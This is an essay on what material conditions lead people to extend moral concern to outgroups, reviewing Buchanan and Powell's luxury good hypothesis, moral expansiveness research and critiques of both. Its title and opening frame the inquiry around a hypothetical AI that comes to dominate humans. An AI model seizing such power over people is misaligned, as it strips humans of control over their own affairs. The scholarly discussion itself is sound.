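# Material conditions for the moral inclusion of outgroups, and whether they would hold for a dominant AI

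## What does it mean for a group to be morally included or excluded?

People extend moral concern to outsiders in some times and places and withhold it in others. One prominent family of explanations points to material conditions: people widen their concern when they are prosperous and feel safe, and narrow it under scarcity or threat. The reasons for this variation matter most to the weak. In 1807 the British Parliament outlawed a transatlantic slave trade that was still highly profitable. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, judge from the historical debate that a social movement appealing to moral concern did more to end the trade than economic interest did. The law freed nobody already in slavery, but the stronger side gave something up partly because it had come to feel moral concern for the weaker side. Humans could one day be the weaker side, if an AI came to dominate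 them. Whether such an AI might extend moral concern to them depends on what produces that concern in the powerful, and on whether the same causes could act on a machine.

An outgroup is a set of people or other beings whom a group regards as not belonging to it, such as foreigners, a religious minority or animals. A group morally includes an outgroup when it counts the outgroup's interests for their own sake, in belief, conduct or law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status the same way: an animal has it if there is some reason to avoid its suffering on account of the animal itself, regardless of the consequences for others. Protecting an outgroup only for other reasons is not moral inclusion. Kant, for example, thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit could lead them to mistreat humans, which is a reason to protect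 animals for the sake of humans.

Strategic tolerance means leaving others unharmed, or dealing with them fairly, only because it is in one's own interest. For example, a merchant who trades with a foreign port weighs goods honestly and pays his debts because he would soon lose his suppliers if he cheated. He would not object if a conqueror enslaved everyone in the port, as long as the goods kept arriving at the same price, because the foreigners' welfare does not matter to him at all.

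The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who have worked out the fullest theory of when inclusion grows and shrinks, draw their main distinction along the same line in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They call a morality inclusivist if it doesn't limit moral standing by race, nationality, species or the like, and doesn't make outsiders' standing depend on whether it serves insiders. Exclusivist moralities reserve full standing for the group. On what they call the strategic conception of morality, only those who can contribute to cooperation or disrupt it have standing, so a severely disabled person who can do neither has none. By the same logic, a conquered people with nothing left to offer and no means of resistance would have none either.

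Strategic tolerance lasts only while it benefits the stronger party, which may find that it gains more by harming the weaker one. A relation is security-driven when the stronger party acts on the weaker mainly to remove or contain a danger, and resource-driven when it acts mainly to obtain what the weaker party uses or holds.

Attitudes, conduct and law can differ in whether they include a group. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was widespread and federal law barred Chinese immigrants from citizenship. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, one refused them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that answered said no. The law and the owners' stated attitudes excluded the couple, but the staff served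 them. Dockery and Bedeian argue in *Attitudes versus actions* (1989) that readers have commonly misunderstood the result as a gap between attitudes and behavior. They say LaPiere was really worried that a questionnaire may fail to capture an attitude at all, if an attitude is a tendency to act. On either reading, survey answers are a poor guide to how people treat a group. But being served doesn't prove inclusion either, because a hotelkeeper with empty rooms has a commercial reason to take any guest who can pay.

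### The moral circle

The standard image for moral inclusion is a circle, with the beings who count inside it and everyone else outside. Anthis and Paez trace the image to Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century who described rings of duty around each person, strongest toward those nearest. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky described the circle of benevolence as expanding from the family to the class, the nation, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which credits much of the expansion to reasoning.

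The image of a circle is too simple. Anthis and Paez describe something more like a gradient, which runs from extreme devotion to wanting a being to suffer and has several dimensions, including physical distance, social distance and similarity to oneself. A society can also start including some beings while it stops including others, so whether its circle has grown depends on how one counts. In one of their examples, a society stops giving consideration to one group of 1,000 individuals and starts giving it to two groups of 100 each. The circle has grown by number of groups but shrunk by number of individuals. They settle on a gross measure, under which a circle has expanded if some beings who had less than full consideration now get more, whatever has happened to the rest. By that definition, expansion is easy to find, and a society can expand and contract its circle in the same decade.

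The amount of harm a society does is also a bad guide to the size of its moral circle. Factory farming multiplied the suffering of animals by changing what people could do to them, but as *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* points out, it probably did not narrow the circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further and doubts that there is a general trend toward expansion. *The Narrowing Circle* lists beings that modern societies have dropped from moral concern, starting with the gods. Ancient states consulted oracles as a normal part of government, and when a Greek messenger reported that the god Pan had stopped him on the road to complain of neglected sacrifices, the legislature listened respectfully and remedied the neglect. Ancestors have lost their offerings and tended graves, and most people cannot name theirs beyond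 a generation or two. Courts set aside the wishes of the dead for their property, and people have burned Egyptian mummies for fuel and ground them into paint.

One reply is that nobody wrongs a god by ceasing to believe in it. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis making a parallel point about witches, that people who stop executing them because they no longer think they exist have changed their minds about a fact and made no moral advance. Aaron Gertler's summary, *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, accepts this for the gods and concludes that their loss leaves the expanding circle more or less intact. Gwern answers that believers still far outnumber atheists in most countries, and sacred places give way to profitable construction anyway. But Gwern also suspects that most professed believers do not really believe, which weakens this answer because the change could again be one of factual belief. The treatment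 of the dead is harder to explain this way, since everyone agrees that they existed and had wishes, and many societies once gave those wishes much more weight. Judicial torture does not fit a steady trend either. In parts of northern Europe it spread under Roman rule, receded, came back with the revival of Roman law and receded again.

Gwern points out that the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, although people have continued to spy against it. He doubts that this reflects better morals. The country has two friendly neighbors, an ocean on either side and the strongest military in the world, so a traitor can do it little damage. Gwern expects the leniency would vanish under a real threat. If this conjecture is right, some of what looks like a wider moral circle is due only to the absence of danger.

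### Measuring moral concern

Early psychological studies asked people to sort beings into or out of the moral circle, but the answers depended on the instructions. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, a review by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), reports that people asked which beings to exclude ended up with larger circles than people asked which to include. In-or-out sorting also doesn't distinguish strong obligations from weak ones.

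The main instrument now is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) designed in *Moral expansiveness* to measure how many kinds of being a person cares about and how much. Respondents place 30 entities, three from each category, in one of four zones. Entities in the inner circle are owed the highest concern, and the respondent feels personally responsible for their treatment. Those in the outer circle get moderate concern and a much weaker sense of obligation. Those on the fringes get minimal concern and no obligation, and those outside the boundary are entities for which moral concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". Each entity earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points according to its zone, so totals run from 0 to 90 and each category can receive at most 9. In the first study, 117 Americans recruited online averaged 44, and the highest score was 67 points above the lowest.

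| Category | Entities | Average (0–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | fellow citizen, neighbor, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered | president, soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized | gay person, person with a mental disability, refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | foreigner, supporter of the opposing party, person of another religion | 4.52 |
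| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

Murderers and terrorists rank below rose bushes in moral concern, so being human is evidently not enough to put someone near the center of the moral circle. Crimston and colleagues leave open why villains rank so low, and we cannot tell from the ranking alone whether people fear them or believe they deserve punishment.

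The score has some connection to what people do. In one of the studies, each additional point raised the odds that a participant would join a letter-writing campaign for the rights of nonhuman animals by about 6 percent, although the margin of error included no effect. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a ten-item version. Its scores have modest correlations with favoring the needs of foreigners over national interests (0.19) and with a stated willingness to die for others in a hypothetical scenario involving an evil dictator (0.27). The ten items' internal consistency, a measure of how far answers to different items move together (1 is the maximum), was 0.84 in the pilot study but only 0.58 in one sample of a later study, *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*.

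A bigger problem for this report is that the total doesn't show who is included. Someone who puts every human except the villains in the inner circle, and everything else outside the boundary, scores 45. So does someone who puts family, friends, animals, plants and landscapes in the inner circle and every other human outside the boundary, though a refugee would fare much better with the first person.

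A score above zero does not imply protection, either. Chickens, fish and bees average a little under one point each, which puts them roughly in the fringes, defined as entities the respondent owes nothing. These low scores fit how Americans treat farmed animals. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87 percent of US adults agreed that these animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, and an estimate that around 99 percent of them live on factory farms. The scale records what individuals profess, usually in calm circumstances. It does not measure a society's laws, and a single sitting cannot show how much of that concern would last through a famine or a war.

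### The view that evolution made humans tribal

Some writers think human nature sharply limits how far moral inclusion can extend. Buchanan and Powell call this view evoconservatism. It starts from a widely held account of how morality evolved. Small bands of hunter-gatherers had to cooperate to bring down large, dangerous animals, and cooperation fails if some members take the meat without sharing the risk. Shared norms, backed by punishment, kept these free riders in check. But punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage, and in many models the habit spreads only if bands with punishers regularly defeat and replace bands without them, which requires frequent and deadly conflict. In that setting, concern for one's own band was an advantage, while concern for the neighboring band was a handicap. On this account, morality arose as an arrangement among members of a group, partly for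 use against other groups.

The evidence for the warfare step is mixed. Archaeologists have found no skeletons with embedded spear points from the period in which morality probably emerged, and the anthropologist Raymond Kelly dates true warfare to the rise of farming. Buchanan and Powell still think early conflict was important, mainly because it seems to have left people biased toward their own group, a bias that appears in children at around age three and in every culture studied. But hostility to outsiders varies more across cultures than favoritism toward insiders does, which is evidence against the view that both are fixed.

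Evoconservatives also draw political conclusions. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue against building international law on cosmopolitan principles because we should not expect altruism to extend to people who are physically and culturally distant. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has written that parochial love "may be the most we can accomplish", though Buchanan and Powell find it unclear how much he means this to imply about moral conduct. In its strong forms, the view is that inclusive morality is a mere aspiration, that any gains will erode, or that humanity has already gone about as far as it can. A milder form is only that evolved tendencies will hinder efforts at inclusion. Buchanan and Powell largely accept the mild form but consider it uninteresting because it does not rule out any particular reform.

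Buchanan and Powell argue against the strong forms of this view that a trait can be evolved without being fixed. Some plants have evolved to grow tall in a crowded forest and wide in an open field, and human morality could be flexible in a similar way. People with limited sympathy can still respect the rights of strangers they do not love, especially where institutions help them to. Large numbers of people now accept moral limits on how they treat foreigners and animals who can do nothing for them in return, which would be very hard to explain if human nature were purely tribal. But exclusion has been common enough that a theory has to explain it too. Buchanan and Powell propose that inclusivist morality is a luxury good, likely to become widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions in which human morality evolved.

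## How do Buchanan and Powell explain the growth and shrinking of moral inclusion?

Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusivist morality is adaptively plastic, meaning that people have evolved to develop it or not, depending on cues in their environment. Biologists use the term for traits like the armor of some water fleas, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armor slows a flea down and takes energy to build, so a flea in safe water does better without it. On Buchanan and Powell's account, people develop exclusivist morality when they detect threat cues, signs that in the ancestral past reliably accompanied outsiders who attacked, exploited or infected people or competed with them for resources.

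A band that excludes its neighbors loses chances to trade with them, marry into their families and form alliances, and it is more likely to stumble into fights that leave both sides worse off. Those losses may be worth accepting where outsiders are dangerous, but elsewhere a band that can relax its hostility will do better than one that cannot. Natural selection would therefore have favored flexibility if early humans met both situations often enough, and Buchanan and Powell think they did. They cite research suggesting that hominids traded over long distances before they had language. They also point out that hunter-gatherers commonly marry outside the group and fight alongside allies, which would be very difficult for people with a fixed hostility to strangers.

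A person can pick up a threat cue without ever meeting an outsider. Parents and teachers can tell a child that the people across the river steal and carry disease, so the child can learn of the danger without first being robbed or infected. But a false rumor can have the same effect as a true warning.

Buchanan and Powell first call this mechanism a toggle, then suggest that readers may prefer to think of a dial. A morality can be more or less inclusive, and it can include some beings while excluding others, as when a country punishes cruelty to dogs and turns refugees away. A plant that adjusts its growth to the angle of the sunlight may be a better comparison than the flea. They say the choice of image makes no difference to their theory, but it affects what researchers should look for. A toggle would produce a sudden change at some level of threat, whereas a dial would produce a little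 more exclusion with each additional cue. Buchanan and Powell expect the gradual pattern, which also better fits the wide spread of scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale.

### The harsh conditions of the ancestral environment

The environment of evolutionary adaptation, or EEA, is the set of ancestral conditions in which human moral capacities are thought to have evolved. Buchanan and Powell list three features of it that commonly favored exclusion:

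- Groups competed severely for resources, and they produced so little that sharing with outsiders was dangerously expensive.
- They had no institutions, such as markets or security arrangements, to help them cooperate peacefully with other groups, although they did have ways of restraining bullies at home.
- They ran a high risk from parasites, both biological and social. Foreigners could carry germs to which a band had no immunity, and newcomers could take without contributing or ignore norms they had never learned.

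The list covers two ways in which hard conditions could narrow moral concern, and Buchanan and Powell do not clearly separate them. The first is that people may have too little to share. A family with only a day's food cannot give it away, however kindly it feels toward strangers. Counting animals' interests would also have meant giving up a lot, because, as Buchanan and Powell note, early groups relied on animals for protein, skins and bone. The second is that fear of an epidemic or a hostile neighbor can harden attitudes even among people who have plenty to share. Economic growth reduces how much people must sacrifice to include others, but they can still be afraid when they are rich.

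In *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) develops the argument that moral inclusion depends on having resources to spare. At first, a group that used resources to help outsiders risked losing out to groups that did not. Humans then became so good at reshaping their surroundings that they could survive and multiply with something to spare, which he calls surplus reproductive success. After that, a group could help outsiders without losing out.

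Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, finds tensions in how the theory uses the idea of an EEA. Buchanan has since argued that there was no single EEA, because the pressures toward tribalism varied by place and period. If so, resemblance to the EEA is too vague a standard for judging whether a modern society's conditions are harsh, and the three conditions on the list have to be used instead. The condition about institutions is complicated because, according to *The Evolution of Peace*, the factors that enable groups to live in peace also make wars larger and more destructive.

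Buchanan and Powell look for supporting evidence in chimpanzees and bonobos. Chimpanzees depend on scattered food, and their groups often raid one another and kill, while bonobos have abundant food in one place and their groups get along fairly peacefully. Humans are equally related to both species, so we can't tell from kinship alone which one early humans resembled. But bonobos have smaller teeth, shorter faces and paler patches than chimpanzees. These juvenile-looking features also appear in domesticated animals and seem to be a side effect of selection against aggression. This suggests that bonobos became peaceful after their line split from the chimpanzees', and that the common ancestor of all three species was more like a chimpanzee.

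The comparison fits the idea that plentiful food favors peace between groups, although the two species may differ in many other ways that could explain the contrast. It is weak evidence for plasticity, because bonobos may have become gentler through selection over many generations. They would then inherit their gentleness, much as a species of flea might lose the ability to grow armor. To demonstrate plasticity, a researcher would have to show that the same kind of animal behaves differently when its conditions change.

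Buchanan and Powell also consider the possibility that the earliest humans lived in tiny, isolated families and cooperated with anyone they met, because anyone they met was probably a relative. As groups grew and ran into each other, cultures that taught people to distinguish "us" from "them" would have done better. If so, exclusion came later, and people would still be capable of both inclusion and exclusion. The case against fixed human tribalism therefore doesn't depend on the apes or on the claim that flexibility is an adaptation. But this account would weaken the analogy with the flea, whose armor is an evolved response to a particular cue.

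### Inclusion as a luxury good

From this account of plasticity Buchanan and Powell derive three hypotheses:

- **H1.** Inclusivist morality is a luxury good: it is likely to be "widespread and stable" only in highly favorable conditions, namely where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the EEA.
- **H2.** Inclusivist gains can erode if these harsh conditions return, or if "significant numbers of people" come to believe that they exist.
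- **H3.** Normal cognitive biases, combined with "defective social-epistemic practices," can cause people to believe wrongly that such conditions exist, especially if individuals with power and prestige have an interest in spreading the false belief.

Social-epistemic practices are the ways in which a society spreads beliefs and decides whom to trust as an expert.

Economists use the term "luxury good" differently, to mean something on which people spend a growing share of their income as they get richer. If a household's income doubles from 100 to 200 and its spending on restaurants triples from 5 to 15, restaurant meals are a luxury, even though the household needs no minimum income to eat out occasionally. Under H1, escaping harsh conditions is necessary for inclusion, but further wealth might add nothing, so a very rich society need not be more inclusive than a comfortable one. Income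 is also not the only thing that counts, since a country with large oil revenues has not met the condition if it is in a civil war.

As worded, H1 also allows exceptions. A few people may be inclusive in terrible conditions, and a whole society might be inclusive for a while. Buchanan and Powell don't say exactly how rich or safe a society must be, so borderline cases are hard to judge.

Harsh conditions and exclusivist morality can each make the other worse. Suppose a town hit by an epidemic expels its foreign merchants. It loses their trade and becomes poorer, and the merchants' home city now has a grievance against it, so the townspeople have two more reasons to fear outsiders. Buchanan and Powell add that research connects exclusivist attitudes with dogmatism and fear of uncertainty, which make people less willing to question their own norms. Inventions and institutions can break this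 cycle. Better farming and the division of labor produce a surplus that lets people share with less sacrifice, medicine reduces the danger of infection, and trade gives each side a reason to keep the peace. But if prosperity and inclusion each promote the other, a correlation between them can't by itself show how much of the inclusion is due to prosperity.

H2 implies that these gains are insecure. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, were surprised that the book did not discuss climate change more. They argue that if the theory is right, climate change could be disastrous for moral progress, because it threatens many people's material security, and extreme weather and social upheaval would make conditions seem even harsher than they are.

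Favorable conditions make moral inclusion possible but do not guarantee it. The end of a threat removes a reason for hostility without giving people a reason to care about the other group. Buchanan and Powell expect that for most of history even friendly relations between groups rested on self-interested, strategic tolerance. People also favor their own group when they feel no hostility toward others, and this favoritism alone can produce serious discrimination.

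Buchanan and Powell explain the step from tolerance to inclusion by a further human ability, which they call open-ended normativity. This is the ability to put into words the norms we have been following, criticize them and change them. Whether large numbers of people do so depends on their society. British abolitionists, for example, had a literate public, a free press and a government that responded to opinion. Buchanan also points to a culture in which people expect reasons from one another, and to "moral pioneers", who don't have to be saints to lead a change.

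Norms can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Buchanan and Powell cite a well-known explanation of the honor culture of the American South. Many of the region's settlers were Scotch-Irish herders, whose livestock was easy to steal and who traditionally deterred thieves with a reputation for violence. Their descendants kept much of this code long after they had police to protect them. So a rich, safe society that excludes people does not refute H1, since it may lack some other condition or its norms may not yet have adjusted to its conditions.

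### How false beliefs about threat take hold

Beliefs about threat can be badly wrong, and Buchanan and Powell trace many of the errors to ordinary habits of thought. The anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that young children sort people into kinds and assume that the members of each kind share a hidden essence that determines how they behave. Racism can build on this habit, though the habit alone does not make children racist. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie describes how people can then conclude that a whole group is dangerous after one member does something violent or dangerous. They do not generalize this way from good deeds, so a foreigner who robs a shop is much more likely to shape what people think of foreigners than one who returns a lost wallet. People also tend to blame an outsider's bad behavior on character and an insider's on circumstances.

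If people thought about human groups only as they think about animal species, they should generalize from good and bad behavior alike. Buchanan and Powell argue that people generalize more readily from bad behavior because wrongly trusting a stranger was more dangerous than wrongly shunning one. In the EEA, a person who trusted a hostile stranger could die, while a person who shunned a friendly one lost only an opportunity. When one mistake is much more harmful than another, evolution should favor minds that often make the less harmful mistake to avoid the more harmful one.

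Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that trusting a hostile stranger costs 100, that shunning a friendly one costs 5, and that the other two outcomes cost nothing. If *p* is the chance that a stranger is hostile, trusting has an expected cost of 100*p* and shunning has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). Shunning is cheaper when

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 5/105 = 1/21.

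A person should therefore shun strangers once more than about 5 percent of them are hostile. If one stranger in ten is hostile, trusting strangers leads to an average loss of 10 and shunning them to an average loss of 4.5, so it is better to shun them all, even though nine in ten are not hostile.

Institutions can change the result of this calculation. Suppose police and courts reduce the harm a hostile stranger can do from 100 to 20, and a busy market raises what people lose by shunning a friendly one from 5 to 20. Shunning strangers is then the better choice only if more than half of them are hostile. People who inherited a bias suited to the old numbers would be far too suspicious.

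This argument explains wariness better than it explains moral exclusion. Someone can avoid a stranger on a dark road and still think it would be wrong to hurt him. Caution alone doesn't explain the belief that the stranger doesn't count morally, and much of the rest of the explanation is the influence of people who benefit from hostility.

In Buchanan and Powell's account, propagandists first persuade people that a group is different in ways that justify hostility. German schools under the Nazis taught children to identify Jews by the supposed shape of their noses. Propagandists then portray the group as less than human. Nazi propaganda depicted Jews as a bacillus and as plague-carrying rats, and the propaganda that fueled the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Such images arouse the fear and disgust that people feel toward disease and weaken the inhibition against harming a fellow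 human. People who think their enemies cannot reason will also see no point in negotiating with them.

Buchanan and Powell see dehumanizing propaganda as evidence that most people already believe human beings as such deserve consideration. Otherwise, nobody would need to deny that the victims were human. This denial worked alongside ordinary morality in Nazi Germany, where a manual instructed teachers to instill the Golden Rule in their pupils and to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

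The feared group can also come from within a society. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many eugenicists believed that people with bad heredity caused crime and poverty, and that charity and welfare were helping them have more children than everyone else. They described inheritance as a kind of infection and calculated how much wealth these supposed defectives would consume. Some predicted a return to primitive scarcity. Someone who believed this could see forced sterilization as an emergency measure, like quarantine. Buchanan and Powell point out that the eugenicists' warnings closely match the dangers of the EEA, from disease to free-riding. This match is good evidence that propagandists use the cues the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that the propaganda worked, because leaders may also choose images that suit a hostility their audience already feels.

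People who wrongly believe they are under threat can act in ways that make the threat real. If one country wrongly thinks its neighbor is planning an attack and moves troops to the border as a precaution, the neighbor may mistake them for an invasion force and mobilize too. The political scientist Robert Jervis documented how states misread defensive moves in this way. Buchanan and Powell see a similar loop in the ghetto, where a majority forces a minority into squalid housing and later cites the disease and crime there as proof that the minority is dangerous.

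Their largest example is the lead-up to the Second World War. The leaders of Germany, Italy and Japan came to believe that nations must dominate or perish, and that a country is safe only if it controls all the raw materials its economy needs. Given those premises, it was rational to attack before rivals grew stronger and to seize resources before anyone else did. The premises were false, but by wrecking the League of Nations and attacking their neighbors, these governments made the world much more like the one they had imagined. The democracies then found it harder to keep to their own principles, and they dehumanized their enemies in propaganda and bombed German and Japanese cities to terrorize civilians.

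### Does the response form in childhood or in adulthood?

In much of their account, Buchanan and Powell tie exclusivist morality to the cues people encounter while their moral capacities are developing. Similarly, a water flea either grows armor or doesn't during a short window, and its form is then fixed for life. But H2 and the propaganda examples also concern adults who abandon inclusive attitudes they once held. The philosopher Clarke (2019) notices this mismatch in *The Space Between* and suggests that the theory would work better with a facultative trait, which can switch on and off throughout life.

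Childhood cues alone cannot explain rapid change. Suppose people spend about 60 years as adults, in a population of constant size. Each year roughly one adult in 60 dies and a new one comes of age, so five years after conditions change, only about 8 percent of adults have grown up since the change. Even if the new conditions made exclusivists of them all, and none would otherwise have been one, the share of exclusivists among adults would rise by only 8 percentage points. Some of the changes the theory is meant to cover are faster. As evidence for H1, Buchanan and Powell cite the tendency of people in rich countries to favor unusually harsh policies toward foreigners during outbreaks such as Ebola, which last months or a few years. For attitudes to change that quickly, adults must be responding to what they currently believe.

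Buchanan and Powell say at one point that groups could shift between responses both within and across generations. They add that nobody knows the exact developmental pathway, and that their theory requires only a fairly reliable one. But the two versions have different implications for how attitudes change. If childhood is decisive, people who grew up during a war should stay wary of outsiders through decades of peace, while a brief panic should leave most adults much as they were. If current beliefs are decisive, all age groups should become more hostile together and recover together when the danger passes.

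Both could be true. Childhood might set how easily a person becomes alarmed, and later events might determine whether they do. Together, the two explanations would fit both the slow decline of Southern honor culture and the quick reaction to an epidemic. But each would need its own evidence, since the flea is a good model only for how children develop, and we can learn little from data on children's development about how adults react to a scare.

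The theory can also accommodate almost any outcome. If people in a rich and safe country turn on a minority, a defender can say that they must have felt threatened or, if they didn't, that their culture may have lagged behind. Buchanan and Powell anticipate the objection that no single observation could refute their theory. They reply that philosophers of science no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard, and that a model should be judged by what it helps to explain. This is a reasonable defense of a broad framework, but it doesn't tell us whether H1 and H2 are true.

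Researchers can still test both hypotheses if they measure how threatened people feel separately from how hostile they are, or change the sense of threat in an experiment. The clearest evidence against H1 would be a large population that was poor and insecure, and knew it, yet remained inclusive for generations. Buchanan and Powell discuss one possible case, the vegetarianism of some Jains, Hindus and Buddhists. They reply that laws protecting animals became widespread only recently and mainly in prosperous societies. They add that these vegetarians may have been trying to escape the cycle of reincarnation rather than acting for the animals' sake. That motive is only a possibility, and it would have to be shown for each tradition.

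### Objections from other philosophers

The philosopher Sterelny (2019), in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*, agrees that human morality is plastic and that the evoconservatives are wrong, but he thinks Buchanan and Powell's theory begs the question against moralities in which people's obligations depend on their relationships and group memberships. Buchanan and Powell treat a shift away from such moralities as progress. To defend that judgment in purely naturalistic terms, they would need to say which natural facts make moral claims true, and Sterelny doubts that any such account would justify their liberal intuitions.

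This is a serious problem for a theory of moral progress, but it doesn't affect the causal claims. H1 to H3 are about when inclusion spreads and recedes, so they could all be true even if exclusivist morality were correct. Similarly, a doctor can explain why people grow taller in rich countries without thinking it is better to be tall.

Sterelny also has a different view of where moral thinking came from. *Cooperation, Culture, and Conflict* contrasts his picture of human cooperation with one based on selection between groups. It emphasizes two transitions, first from the social life of great apes to cooperative foraging, and later from foraging bands to complex, hierarchical societies. This disagreement matters for the causal claims because if violence between groups had less to do with the origin of morality, there is less reason to expect a special evolved sensitivity to dangerous outsiders.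 The best reply is that direct evidence of how living people respond to threat can support H1 and H2 whatever happened in the Pleistocene.

Clarke also criticizes more broadly the "received view" that morality began as a tool for hunting and war. She argues that Buchanan and Powell accept too much of it, and in particular that they are too ready to call ethnocentrism innate. The bias appears at around age three, which she considers late compared with behaviors that emerge within days or weeks of birth. By that age, a child looked after mainly by relatives has had plenty of time to learn that help usually comes from people who look like them. She also thinks that finding the bias in every culture is weak evidence that it is innate, since cooking is found in every culture too and nobody considers it innate.

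Clarke also thinks the received view leaves out women, and she offers another account of the origin of morality. Human babies are unusually helpless, and hunter-gatherer children depend on others for food for about 15 years. Hunter-gatherer mothers give birth every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees. A mother therefore often had several dependent children at once and needed help from grandmothers, siblings and others in the group. Carers had to work out what an infant wanted, control their own impulses, share food among children with different needs and judge whom to trust with a baby. On this account, concern for others began with mothers and infants and had already spread to the wider group without war.

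Clarke concedes that her story might change the theory only a little. Mothers can be ruthless toward anyone who seems to threaten a child, and they care for children only when their own circumstances allow it. Policy would still aim mainly to ensure that people grow up safe, supported and well provided for, perhaps with more emphasis on good parenting. Buchanan and Powell can also reply that their hypotheses would hold even if children learned to be ethnocentric. But the objection affects how far the theory extends, because an evolved response to threat should appear wherever humans live, while a learned one might be missing in a society that had never taught it, however hard times became.

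In *Butchering Benevolence*, the philosopher Sauer (2019) raises a third objection, which accepts the luxury good hypothesis and uses it against Buchanan and Powell. People most need inclusion where poverty and violent conflict are worst, but according to H1, inclusion is least likely to take hold there. So the evoconservatives are right about the places where inclusion matters most, and moral progress seems to require the conditions it is supposed to bring about.

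Buchanan and Powell can accept most of this. Evoconservatives attribute the limit to human nature, which nobody can do much about, while Buchanan and Powell attribute it to people's circumstances. For poor and violent places, they recommend disease control, physical security, economic development and institutions that link groups in peaceful cooperation. These measures can start before the local population becomes inclusive. Sauer himself agrees that there is a way out of the circle if something other than inclusive attitudes can start the process.

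One of Sauer's two candidates is to change what disgusts people. He argues that men in India who mistreat women often do so because menstruation disgusts them, rather than because they place women outside the moral community. He says disgust can fade quickly, as it has toward interracial couples in many places, and that, unlike sympathy, it can change even when times are hard. That may be too optimistic, because Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that disgust toward outsiders grows when people see signs of infectious disease, which is common in the places Sauer has in mind. Sauer allows that the empirical details of his proposal may be wrong.

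Sauer's other candidate is institutions that make people's attitudes matter less. In a market, millions of strangers cooperate to produce a pen, although hardly any of them care about the person who will write with it. In elections, ambitious politicians have to serve the majority at least to some extent to win power. These institutions plainly work, and they can work among people with narrow sympathies. Sauer adds that they may later widen those sympathies, citing experiments in which people from market societies treat strangers more fairly.

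Until that happens, though, these institutions produce only strategic tolerance, which gives nobody a reason to protect people who have nothing to sell or minorities too small to affect an election.

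## What else might explain why moral concern widens?

In Buchanan and Powell's theory, safety and a surplus make moral inclusion possible, but culture and institutions have to bring it about. Other scholars give more weight to one cause, whether a secure childhood, a rising income, profitable dealings with outsiders, or pressure from people who argue and protest. All of these could contribute, and in a peaceful, growing, trading democracy they all favor wider moral concern. The explanations lead to different predictions when some of the causes are present and others are missing, for example when a group is rich and safe but has no further use for its neighbors.

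### A secure childhood

*Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007) bases a theory of changing values on two hypotheses. The first is that people care most about whatever they are short of. A family that may go hungry this winter puts food and order first, while a family that never worries about food can give more weight to freedom. The second is that people form their basic values mostly before adulthood and change them slowly afterward. Someone who grew up hungry may still hoard food and distrust strangers long after becoming rich.

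In this theory, hostility to outsiders can be realistic when food is very scarce. If a territory can feed only one tribe and a second moves in, perhaps only one will survive. People in that position unite behind a strong leader, punish nonconformists and reject foreigners. Once they can take survival for granted, they need a disciplined group less. According to Inglehart and Welzel, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, a culture's emphasis then moves from conformity to diversity and from state authority to individual autonomy. After the Second World War, the developed countries had peace, fast growth and welfare states, so an unusually large share of their children grew up taking survival for granted.

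This is close to the luxury good hypothesis but more definite about timing. Thirty years after conditions improve, everyone over 30 has spent at least part of childhood under the old ones. A country could therefore be rich for decades while people who grew up poor still run it. The theory also implies that the young will be more tolerant than the old and will stay that way as they age. If people became less tolerant with age, every generation would follow the same path and society would not become more tolerant.

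The sociologist Robert Brym argued that shifts away from these values were evidence against the theory. Inglehart replied in *After Postmaterialism* that he had never called the shift toward them inevitable, and that it depends on rising security. This reply is fair as long as researchers measure security separately from intolerance.

It is less clear that the theory explains moral inclusion at all. People who value self-expression may stop demanding that their neighbors conform, yet care no more than before about what happens to them. Someone can accept a neighbor's religion and still buy shirts made in a sweatshop. The cause of the tolerance is also uncertain, because the generations that grew up safer also spent longer in school. Inglehart and Welzel treat intellectual independence as part of the same process as material independence, so comparing generations doesn't show which of the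 two produced the tolerance.

### Rising living standards

The economist Benjamin Friedman thinks that growth matters more than wealth. Friedman (2005), in *The Moral Case for Growth*, warns that "merely being rich is no bar" to a society's becoming intolerant once enough of its citizens stop getting ahead. Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, explains that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. When they are clearly doing better than they used to, they feel less need to do better than others. When their incomes stall, the only satisfaction left is to be ahead of someone else, and one way to do that is to keep immigrants or minorities out of good jobs.

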